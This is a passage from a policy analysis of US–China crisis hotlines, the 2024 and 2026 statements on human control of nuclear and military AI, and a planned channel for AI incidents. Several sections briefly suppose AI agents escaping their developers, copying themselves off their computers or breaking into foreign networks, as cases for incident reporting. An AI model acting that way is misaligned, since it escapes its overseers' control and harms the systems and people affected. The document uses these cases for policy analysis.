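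The Americans can also point out that Beijing answers when it wants to. China and India have at least six hotlines along their disputed border, which battalion and brigade commanders can use immediately, without the 48-hour window. China agreed to a naval hotline with Vietnam while relations were improving, but left the Philippines' calls unanswered during a dispute. In 2023, Ely Ratner, then an assistant secretary of defense, accused Beijing of opening and closing lines simply to show pleasure or displeasure.

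This weakens but does not refute the claim that the Chinese system cannot allow quick conversations. A brigade commander on the Indian border can discuss where a patrol went without committing his government to anything, but a defence minister speaking after an aircraft has come down cannot easily avoid doing so.

The Jamestown Foundation concludes that an unanswered call suggests Chinese leaders do not fear immediate escalation. It would be risky for American officials to rely on this, because they can't tell from an unanswered call alone why China didn't answer. Chinese leaders may be frightened and still undecided, and Wang Xue of Nanjing University writes that China sometimes refuses calls deliberately to show resolve.

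### Does a safety device encourage risk?

Crisis lines may create what economists call moral hazard, in which people who have insurance take more risks. Freeman and McFarland describe the Chinese view of hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders". Stokes and Cooper trace the logic to Thomas Schelling, who argued that a country can make a rival back down by creating a danger that neither side fully controls. A crisis line reduces that danger, so both sides may be willing to take more risks.

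A simple calculation shows what the argument requires. Let *n* be the number of close encounters in a year, *a* the chance that an encounter causes a collision or shooting, and *e* the chance that the incident grows into a war. When these chances are small, the yearly risk of war is roughly

*n* × *a* × *e*.

If a working line halves *e*, the risk of war falls unless encounters more than double or crews become much more careless. A telephone line seems unlikely to double American patrols, especially since Beijing often ignores it. American ships and aircraft kept operating near China even in years when their commanders had little reason to expect Beijing to answer.

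This reply does not answer the Chinese objection, because Beijing dislikes the patrols themselves. If a line halved *e* and raised *n* by half, the risk of war would fall by a quarter, but China would face 50% more patrols. Beijing could reasonably consider that a loss even if Washington considered it a success.

Chinese officials also worry about rules that restrain encounters, even though these rules lower *a* without offering a way out afterwards. A rule about how to fly a reconnaissance mission safely implies that the mission is acceptable.

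Stokes and Cooper suspect that Chinese leaders who felt sure the United States would not escalate might press harder against the Philippines or other neighbours, in actions short of open fighting. By their account, China had sought crisis mechanisms mainly for direct conflict with the US military, the one opponent it did not expect to control in a fight. They therefore recommend including China's neighbours in any new arrangements, but do not suggest closing existing ones.

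### Meetings in 2025 and 2026

The two militaries have talked more regularly since Trump returned to office. They held a working group meeting under the maritime agreement in April 2025 and met again in Honolulu from 18 to 20 November. The November talks aimed to reduce unsafe encounters, according to Heraldez (2025), *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army*. The Chinese navy called the talks frank and constructive but criticised American freedom-of-navigation operations, according to The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*.

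Shortly before, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced that the two countries would set up new military channels. Freeman and McFarland called such announcements a ritual unlikely to have practical effect. In December, Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, pressed for a wider range of contacts, according to the Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025). At the Chinese embassy the following summer, he spoke of repairing a "once-broken" channel and said he wanted it to endure "regardless of broader strategic dynamics" (*DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy*). Unlike the 1972 agreement, the Chinese lines had not endured in that way.

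The maritime working group met in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May 2026. According to Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026), the Chinese navy agreed that communication helps frontline crews avoid miscalculation, and in the same statement opposed close-in reconnaissance. Around the start of September, General Yang Zhibin, whose Eastern Theater Command covers Taiwan, met Paparo in Canada.

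After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). American statements after the summit did not mention it. The Crisis Communications Working Group met for the fourth time in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly.

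The memorandum was still unsigned by 16 November. According to Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of South China Morning Post reporting, China had proposed it and was keen to finish, while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about what it should cover. Experts cited in the summary said the existing arrangements suit accidental collisions but would not be enough for a nuclear crisis or a confrontation over Taiwan.

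From 18 to 20 November, officers met in Shanghai under the maritime agreement while Trump and Xi held talks in Shenzhen. The officers reviewed the year's compliance with the rules of behaviour and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times (2026). Beijing's enthusiasm is welcome, but China has often negotiated crisis arrangements to mend relations after a bad period and then left them unused in the next one. None of the 2025 and 2026 meetings faced a shock like Pelosi's visit.

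### When Beijing answers

Beijing is most likely to answer when the caller has information it wants. In 2020 it wanted to know whether an attack was coming. After the Belgrade bombing, the 2001 collision and the shooting down of the balloon, the Americans mainly wanted to explain or defend something that had already happened. That gave Beijing little reason to answer, and a Chinese leader who listened politely might have seemed to excuse it.

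Time matters as well. Even in 2020, with both sides willing, Milley needed eight days. Freeman and McFarland support Ruhl's proposal for a text link that lets a junior official confirm receipt without giving a formal reply. The 1963 hotline did not oblige leaders to reply either. A text link would suit the Chinese system better than a telephone, because the message could reach the leaders while they were still deciding what to say. Freeman and McFarland also recommend quiet, regular meetings like those the two countries held from the 1950s, before they recognised each other.

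The October 2020 calls are the nearest precedent for reassuring a rival that fears an attack. The Americans had to persuade Beijing that no attack was coming, rather than explain an accident. As far as anyone outside the Chinese leadership can tell, they succeeded, helped by earlier warnings, a postponed exercise and an election date after which the fear would lapse. Esper could postpone the exercise because he had authority over the aircraft. A defence secretary has no such authority over a private laboratory, and a rumour about its newest model has no set end date.

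## The 2024 US–China statement on human control of nuclear weapons and its 2026 sequel

Agreeing on a public statement is easier for Beijing than answering a crisis call, because officials can settle every word before their leader commits. US President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never made this statement before, according to WUTC (2024), an American public radio station. In November 2026 the Trump administration reported a broader understanding with Xi about military decisions in general, but neither government published a text.

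### What the two governments published

The agreement Biden and Xi reached in Lima is a single sentence that appears in each government's published account of the meeting. They signed nothing. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two presidents affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision" to use nuclear weapons. The English account from China's Ministry of Commerce, *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), has the same wording, except that the leaders "stressed" the need. In the Chinese report by Xinhua's Han Mo and Yang Yijun, the clause ends a long sentence about AI governance and roughly means that humans should continue to control the decision.

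The two accounts differ more in the sentences around it:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | Included | Included |
| International cooperation and "AI for good" | Included | Included |
| Addressing the risks of AI systems and improving AI safety | Included | Missing |
| Developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner" | Included | Missing |

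Beijing therefore published the sentence on nuclear weapons and left out the one that would have covered every other military use of AI. Xi may have agreed to the omitted sentence at the meeting, but his government did not want to publish it. The Chinese foreign ministry did not immediately respond to a Reuters request for comment, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) presented the agreement as a choice between people and AI, but the American sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI. Only the surrounding sentences connect it to AI, whereas the Chinese report puts its nuclear clause in the sentence about AI governance. Taken literally, the American wording would also exclude an automatic launch system built from simple switches and sensors. This is an advantage because a government could not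 escape the rule by arguing that its system is too simple to count as AI. The Chinese wording leaves Beijing more room for that argument.

### From unofficial talks to an official sentence

American and Chinese experts had reached much the same position before their governments did. From about 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing ran an unofficial dialogue on AI in national security. According to Gardels, in *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*, John Allen, a retired Marine general and then president of Brookings, led the American side, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the Chinese side. The two sides wanted to learn how each country decides to use AI weapons. Their early questions included which targets should be off limits and how to keep human commanders involved so that a fight did not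 escalate by accident. Fu thought a total ban on AI weapons was unachievable and preferred to apply existing international law to them.

Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that by early 2024 the two teams had agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. They had worked discreetly, partly to make it easier for officials to take up the subject. The sentence in the official 2024 statement resembles theirs, which suggests some influence but does not prove it. The official version also omits responsibility.

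The official track began at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, when Biden and Xi endorsed a government dialogue on AI. Diplomats and experts from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later called it the first meeting of its kind. He admits in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) that the meeting produced no significant results, although the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work.

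The sentence on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, by Sullivan's account, and GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) describes months of reported Chinese resistance. Sullivan says this was because Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and because Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing with Washington would have publicly separated Beijing from Moscow.

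That autumn China had also declined to join a document from a summit in Seoul. A reporter in Lima described it to Sullivan as ruling out AI in nuclear launches. Asked what had changed, Sullivan would not speak for Beijing and said only that the two sides did not have the agreement at Woodside and now did, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). His explanation is plausible, but he ran the American side of the negotiation, and a Chinese official might explain the delay differently.

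### What the sentence leaves open

The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not cover raising the alert level of nuclear forces, moving missiles out of their bases or choosing targets in advance. It also doesn't cover a cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command system, which could frighten a government into using its weapons.

Neither government has published a definition of "control". The term covers a president who personally works through the evidence for an hour and, on a generous reading, one who approves a computer's recommendation thirty seconds after seeing it. Software can also shape the choice earlier, by identifying an object on radar, estimating whether it is a weapon, or ranking possible responses. In 1995 Russian crews had only minutes to interpret the Norwegian research rocket. If software had confidently labelled it an American missile,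 Boris Yeltsin would still have made the final decision, and the Lima sentence would not have covered the software.

A rough calculation shows why this matters. Let *f* be the number of times a year that the warning system wrongly reports an attack, and let *h* be the chance that the human in charge recognises the error. The expected number of mistaken launches a year is

*f* × (1 − *h*).

Suppose there is one false alarm every ten years (*f*) and officers catch 99% of them (*h*). On average, they would miss one every thousand years. If they come to trust a system that has usually been right, and *h* falls to 90%, they would miss one every hundred years. A human is in control in both cases. Better software could also reduce *f* enough to more than offset the fall in *h*, so having a human in control does not determine whether the risk has gone up or down.

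The two governments set up no office to receive questions about the promise, no meetings to review it and no means of checking it. Checking would be hard, since a launch system that waits for a person's order can look the same from outside as one that does not. The wording is also weaker than that of the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, which obliges each side to act when certain events occur. The leaders in Lima only affirmed a need, so it is difficult to accuse either side of a breach.

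### Is it worth anything?

Critics can object that the leaders ruled out something nobody planned to do, and Sullivan partly agrees. When the statement was made, he said he did not believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. In 2026 he accepted that the statement might sound like "diplomatic low-hanging fruit", because hardly any reasonable person would argue against it.

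He answers that the two governments had to start somewhere. In Lima he warned that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field, and the statement showed that they could. But if Beijing never intended to automate its launches, its long resistance was probably about Russia and about accepting American proposals. The agreement is then evidence that China was willing to make some diplomatic concession to deal with Washington, but little evidence about its nuclear plans.

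It is doubtful that the 2024 statement laid the groundwork for anything else. Sullivan said in Lima that he was not predicting further steps, which would depend on China, and that Trump's incoming team had given no assurances about the agreement. Fourteen months later he was still urging the two countries to "get started" on regular senior talks. They agreed to an AI dialogue in September 2026, but under a different US president and after several alarming AI incidents, which probably explain it better than the one-sentence 2024 statement does.

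Defenders can also claim that a government which has publicly accepted a rule will find it awkward to break it. A Chinese complaint in March 2026 gives this some support. According to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*, after reports that the Pentagon was demanding unrestricted access to American companies' AI, Chinese defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin warned against giving algorithms "the power to determine life and death" and said that weapons must stay under human control. China therefore uses the language of human control to embarrass the United States. However, Jiang was talking about AI in war generally, and he did not mention the Lima statement in the remarks TRT World reported. A government that secretly automated part of its nuclear forces would also face no embarrassment until somebody found out.

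The best argument for the sentence may be that a country could later be tempted to go against it. A country that feared a sudden strike on its leaders might want a machine that could retaliate without them. Rules against such a machine are easier to agree on before anyone wants one, and in 2024 neither country had to give up a weapon or a programme to accept the sentence.

### The Shenzhen understanding

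Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI, which he counted among the major achievements of Trump's trip. He used the administration's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence" or SI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* includes three descriptions of the agreement from that interview:

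- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These are three different rules. Under the first, a drone could not fire on a truck unless a person took part in the decision. Under the second, the drone could act alone if the action was not "major". Under the third, a general could approve an offensive and then leave machines to choose every target. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech analysis, asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or only the operation as a whole. Bessent did not explain this or define "major". Washington might consider the sinking of one patrol boat near Taiwan a minor action, and Beijing might not.

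Trump was vaguer. He announced "joint guardrails" at a press conference on 20 November, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). He also told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have guardrails, at least on a minimal basis. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece, which drew on Reuters.

The Chinese account is different. Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The report presents this as Xi's statement, not as an agreement between the two leaders, and the statement does not mention military decisions. The agreed outcome in the report is an action plan for relations between the two countries, and the report says Trump listed super intelligence, agriculture and energy as areas for cooperation. Global Times' *Xi meets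 Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) and Reuters' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026) include the same general sentence about human control. Xi had already used that phrase at the White House in September, as the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) reported, so it is not evidence that he accepted anything new in Shenzhen.

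According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

Bessent was beside Trump when the meeting opened, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, so he was well placed to know what was said. Xi may have accepted a military rule in private and preferred not to publish it, or he may have repeated his general formula, which the Americans took to mean something more specific. The second explanation is easy to believe because Jiang had publicly applied the same formula to weapons in March.

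In both 2024, at Lima, and 2026, the American account included a point about military AI beyond nuclear weapons and the Chinese account left it out, so the omission looks less accidental. China is evidently willing to declare that weapons should stay under human control, but it seems less willing to record that as an agreement with the United States, perhaps because an agreement would give Washington grounds to ask about Chinese weapons.

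### A written sentence and a spoken one

The written Lima promise is much narrower than the Shenzhen promise but more useful in practice. An American diplomat who suspected a breach of the Lima promise could quote Beijing's own text. For the Shenzhen promise, the diplomat could quote only the US treasury secretary, and a Chinese official could truthfully reply that Beijing had published no such commitment.

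The same problem exists inside each country. A Chinese officer can read in Xinhua's report what Xi agreed to about nuclear weapons, but the report from Shenzhen contains only a general principle. Chinese subordinates wait for instructions from the top, so an unpublished promise may never reach the people who design or operate the weapons. American officers have a similar difficulty, since the treasury secretary does not command them and his three versions differ. On 30 September, according to Frudd, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, and its officers would need to know which version applied. Congress has not passed two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve human judgement in military decisions.

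VOA also quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, who says the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents. He warns that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. That would be the same fall in *h* as in the earlier calculation, but in ordinary battles, where commanders make far more decisions and have less time for each.

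Spoken understandings are quicker to reach, though, and sometimes come before a written text. If the Lima sentence needed a year of work, officials could hardly have produced a detailed rule for all military operations in an afternoon. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If both governments' accounts of that meeting included a sentence on military decisions, that would be much stronger evidence of agreement than Bessent's interview.

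### What a frightened rival could infer

The Lima statement would do little to reassure Chinese leaders if they heard that an American laboratory had built a system able to improve itself without human help. They could infer from the statement that a US president, not a machine, was supposed to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But they would mainly fear what the president might do with the new system, such as disabling their defences or forcing them to back down over Taiwan.

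The sentence also gives them no reason to revise *p*, the probability that the report is true, because a government could repeat it honestly whether or not it had made a breakthrough. The Shenzhen understanding has the same weakness. Bessent called the AI race and the military rule "two very different" things, and said of the race that the United States "must stay ahead". At his press conference the same day, Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins". Chinese analysts who read these remarks together would learn that Washington was prepared to limit how it used AI in war but did not intend to limit how powerful its AI became.

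The statement might matter more for how the frightened side responds. If Chinese leaders believed that American AI could soon find their missiles or cut their communications, they might consider letting a machine launch a retaliatory strike if it lost contact with them. They promised in Lima to leave that decision to humans, and Washington could ask them to repeat the promise during such a scare. If they agreed, the Americans would learn little, because they could not verify the promise, but a refusal would be a serious warning.

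The two governments could in principle issue a similar statement about capability, for example that neither has a system that improves itself without people. They would first have to agree on what those words mean. With nuclear weapons, as Sullivan points out, "you basically knew what you were dealing with", but experts disagree about whether AI will take decades to spread or produce superintelligence within a few years. After about five years of meetings, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had discussed the first six terms for a shared glossary, including "autonomy" and "lethality". They compared the definitions each government had already published and did not try to write common ones.

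## The US–China channel for AI incidents agreed in 2026

In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed within days to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. By comparison, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had discussed six terms after about five years. The agreement consists of one sentence in each government's summary of a summit, and neither government published a definition of an incident. Most other details come from a speech by the US treasury secretary and remarks by people close to the talks.

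### From trade talks to an AI channel

In May 2026 Trump became the first US president to visit China since 2017. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), he and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", and he invited Xi to Washington in the autumn. They also chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment.

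In September, the US and Chinese officials who handled trade also discussed AI during a round of economic consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). According to UDN, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired the AI session and agreed to set up a dedicated channel for major AI emergencies and to meet again before the end of the year.

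UDN calls this the first AI dialogue between the two countries, although Biden's officials had met Chinese officials in Geneva 28 months earlier, in May 2024. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), of the American nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, argue for regular talks in *Before the first AI crisis*. They note that US officials had announced plans for an incident line before Trump and Xi met. The presidents therefore approved something their negotiators had already prepared.

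### Two names for one channel

The two governments published their summaries as Xi's state visit of 23–25 September ended. The American one is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints its main points. The Chinese one is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). They differ in small ways:

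| Subject | American summary | Chinese summary |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits "related to SI" | To exchange views on risks and benefits "related to AI" |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
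| The name itself | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Missing |

Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). He wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", which, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* notes, neither confirmed nor denied his account.

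The difference could cause misunderstandings on the line itself. Most specialists use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people in almost every field, and nobody is known to have built one. The White House uses it for all AI. An American duty officer following this usage might report an ordinary out-of-control software agent as an "SI incident", and a Chinese translator could tell his superiors that the Americans had lost control of a superintelligence. On the 1963 hotline, the receiving side translated the messages, so it also bore the risk of mistranslation. The two governments could avoid such confusion by agreeing on message forms in both languages, with each term defined once.

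### What Bessent added in November

Bessent gave the fullest official description on 10 November, at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He said the dialogue was meant to protect both countries from shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two sides to compare ways of "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

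Bessent said the channel would let each country promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to a Russian-language account of the official text by Report (2026), an Azerbaijani news agency. The country whose model is involved would thus do the reporting, as in Article 2 of the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, which requires the side whose weapon is involved to give notice.

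Under Article 3 of the 1971 agreement, a government also reports something strange that it has detected, whoever is responsible. Bessent's description of the AI channel has no equivalent, so it would not cover Ruhl's example of a Chinese call about a third country's AI system, or a call from an American official who noticed a Chinese agent behaving oddly before its developer did. A government would find these reports the easiest to send because it would not have to admit a mistake, and negotiators could add them to the agreement in a sentence.

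### Shenzhen and the November round

The Straits Times expected Trump and Xi to bring the hotline closer to completion when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for more communication about AI risks but does not mention the dialogue or the channel. In an interview the next day, Bessent discussed human involvement in military decisions.

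The dialogue was to continue separately, between officials. UDN reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November as the meeting date, and that their teams had been settling the agenda and participants in person and online. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), writing for the Chinese outlet Caixin, described the meeting as upcoming. These reports do not show whether it took place. They also do not describe a working channel, and on 10 November Bessent had said the two governments were still setting one up.

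A delay would not be unusual. The United States and the Soviet Union opened the 1963 hotline 71 days after signing the memorandum, and the same interval from 25 September 2026 would end on 5 December. But the negotiators of 1963 had already agreed on the cable route, the machines and the encryption. The Board of Trade may be a better comparison. It first met on 13 November, according to The Straits Times, about six months after Trump and Xi chartered it in May. At that pace, the AI channel would start work around March 2027.

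### What counts as an incident

The published texts do not list the events that should lead to a message. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund called Carthage Capital, asked whether an incident meant "a stolen model? an AI-enabled intrusion? a market crash?" in comments reported by The Straits Times. Bessent's description settles some cases more easily than others:

| Event | Does Bessent's description cover it? | Difficulty |
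|---|---|---|
| An American agent breaks into Chinese infrastructure | Yes | The Americans must show that it was not an attack |
| An American agent breaks into an Australian government website, as OpenAI's agents did | Apparently, if it is serious enough | China is not harmed and may only learn about American weaknesses |
| Someone steals an American model | Unclear | The thief may work for the government receiving the notice |
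| Stock markets fall sharply while AI systems are trading | Unclear | It may take days to find out whose systems were responsible |
| A criminal uses a Chinese model, free to download, to help make a biological weapon | Unclear | The developer no longer controls the copy and may not know |

The most detailed public ideas for filling the gap come from the Chinese side. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the China–US AI dialogue in November discuss?"), based on conversations with people including a former OpenAI engineer, a California state senator and participants in unofficial US–China talks. According to a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, the two sides put off specific questions until November because the September talks were so short of time.

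The article proposes that the two governments first agree on grades of risk, including what makes a risk "major" and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would then decide which events to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if a government fails to report. The article argues that without these reports there would be no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop.

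A notification threshold based on harm, such as deaths or financial losses, is easier to apply because both sides can see the damage, but a notice sent after the damage may be too late to help. A threshold based on behaviour, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's computers, would give an earlier warning. Usually only the developer knows about such behaviour at first, so this threshold would work only if companies had to tell their governments.

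The threshold also affects how often anyone uses the line. Notices between the nuclear risk centres alarm nobody because they are routine. A channel reserved for serious AI incidents might carry two or three messages a year, so the arrival of any message would be alarming, and the officers reading it would have had little practice. Grading the messages would help. Reports of minor escapes that the developer had already contained could go out in the lowest grade, and the receiver would get used to seeing them without assuming the worst.

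### Who answers, and how fast

Public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. According to UDN, the two countries are preparing the dialogue through their trade consultations. The two men who lead the dialogue are responsible for economic policy, and neither commands armed forces or runs his country's cyber defences.

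That arrangement would work well for an AI system that had disrupted a stock exchange. For an AI agent in a military network, it could fail as it did in 1995, when the Russian Foreign Ministry received Norway's notice of a research rocket launch but did not pass it on. A warning that reached the US Treasury overnight would have to go to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and probably a private company before anyone could act on it.

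Washington could add AI notices to the work of the State Department's nuclear risk centre at little cost. Beijing has no such centre, but it might be more willing to create one for AI than for nuclear weapons, because other countries could not use an AI centre to ask about the size of its missile force. The choice of ministry would still matter a great deal, since an office that needed political permission to acknowledge a message would leave the Americans guessing, as they often were with the Defense Telephone Link.

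Neither government has set a deadline for replying. Negotiators could adopt Ruhl's idea of confirming receipt without a formal reply, and set a time limit for the confirmation of, say, an hour.

The sender's speed matters more, because it affects whether the receiver believes the message. A government that has launched a secret operation rarely warns the target, since the warning would spoil it. A prompt warning therefore partly answers the researcher Christopher LaRoche's question about how either government could show that an intrusion was not an attack.

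Suppose, using invented figures, that a government whose agent has escaped warns the other side before the other side notices anything in 60% of cases, while an attacker falsely gives such a warning in 5%. If the receiver initially considered an accident and an attack equally likely, an early warning should raise its estimate of the chance of an accident to about 92%. If the victim instead discovers the intrusion itself and hears that it was an accident only after complaining, its estimate should fall to about 30%, because honest governments would usually have spoken sooner. A late excuse would be weak evidence of an accident under most plausible percentages.

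A government could also misuse early warnings. It could send an agent to explore the other side's networks, then report an accidental escape once it had what it wanted, and get credit for openness. This could work once or twice, but a record of past cases, of the kind Yuyuan Tantian wants, would make it harder to repeat, because the other side could see that the supposed escapes kept leading to the same sort of target.

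### Secrets, and the temptation to stay silent

A useful warning about an escaped agent would include the addresses it is using, how it breaks into computers and how to stop it. The agent may be exploiting an unrepaired software flaw, which the receiver could use for its own spying. Its method may also reveal how the developer trained the model. Warnings about AI incidents would therefore often contain secrets, whereas the two governments on the 1963 hotline only had to hide their cipher machines.

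One solution is to send the information in stages. The sender could first state that the AI system is its own, that it did not order the incident, and whether the system is still running. India could have sent Pakistan a similarly short notice in 2022. The sender could then provide addresses and times, which would help the receiver find the intruder without revealing how it got in. It could withhold the method unless damage was continuing.

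Even then, a government has to want to report. Let *s* be the cost of admitting an incident, *v* the chance that the other side would trace it anyway, and *t* the cost of being caught having hidden it. Reporting is the better choice when

*v* × *t* > *s*.

Radar is almost certain to detect a missile launch. If *v* is 90%, the consequences of being caught have to be only slightly worse than those of admitting the incident. An escaped AI agent has nothing that identifies its country of origin, and if *v* is 10%, the consequences of being caught have to be more than ten times as bad. This is the argument for Yuyuan Tantian's proposal that failing to report should have consequences.

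It is hard to see how either government would punish the other for hiding an incident. The United States and China already restrict each other's trade in chips and minerals, and they could hardly impose penalties through a channel that both use voluntarily. Lowering *s* looks more practical. Each side could promise not to publish the other's notices or use them as grounds for sanctions. American pilots who report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA get some protection from penalties, and they send in reports that nobody would otherwise have seen. But a president under pressure at home might not keep such a promise, particularly if Congress learned that a Chinese AI agent had been in an American power grid.

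### Arguments against the channel

American opponents of regulation can object that talks about incidents will turn into talks about limits. The agenda has already grown. In September the two governments agreed to exchange views and warn each other, and by November Bessent was discussing how to test models before release. Abiri argued that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Yuyuan Tantian wants binding requirements and a larger role for other countries. Asked whether the dialogue was enough for governing AI worldwide, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China supported the United Nations as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

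Trump has promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so the channel could lose his support if it came to look like the first step towards a treaty. Both sides of this argument can cite the history of the 1971 accident agreement. It came out of the same negotiations that produced limits on nuclear missiles eight months later, which is roughly what the opponents fear. But the accident agreement itself imposed no limits, and it is still in force long after those limits ended. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", so any drift towards one will probably be slow.

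The relationship between the two countries may also be too weak to support the channel. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Jensen Huang had just resigned as head of Nvidia over an affair with an alleged Chinese spy. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that Bessent's department helped draft the latest curbs. Bessent is therefore in charge of reassuring Beijing about AI while also helping to restrict its supply of AI chips, and he discusses both subjects with the same counterpart.

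The Shenzhen meeting nevertheless went ahead. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called it the friendliest of the year, though he warned that the Nvidia affair could still lead to a major escalation. The outcome was better than in August 2022, when Beijing suspended military channels because of Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. But in November Xi wanted Trump to ease the chip restrictions, so China's cooperation then is a weak test of whether it would keep talking in other disputes. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If it ends badly, an AI channel that is part of the trade talks could end too.

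Moving the line to a separate office, with its own staff and meetings, would reduce that risk. Officials might lose the ability to trade a concession on AI for one on soybeans, as Bessent and He can now. The 1972 naval agreement suggests that this loss would be worth accepting. That agreement survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan partly because the admirals had nothing else to bargain over.

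Chinese officials have their own reasons for suspicion, especially of any proposal that would slow development. The proposals come from the country that is ahead, and Bessent said on 20 November that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times). The same testing rule could also affect the two sides unequally. If testing a new model takes the same amount of computing power in both countries, a developer with a third as much computing power would use three times as large a share of it on the tests. Because Washington restricts the supply of chips, a Chinese developer might see the rule as a second restriction.

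This is a good argument for keeping the incident channel separate from talks about testing. Reporting an escaped agent takes no computing power and delays nobody's research. Beijing's complaint that military hotlines protect American patrols near its coast is also weaker here, because each country's agents can turn up in the other's networks or in those of third countries. China may still worry that Washington would use the line mostly to ask it to explain Chinese hacking, since Bessent has already alleged that Chinese models took part in cyberattacks.

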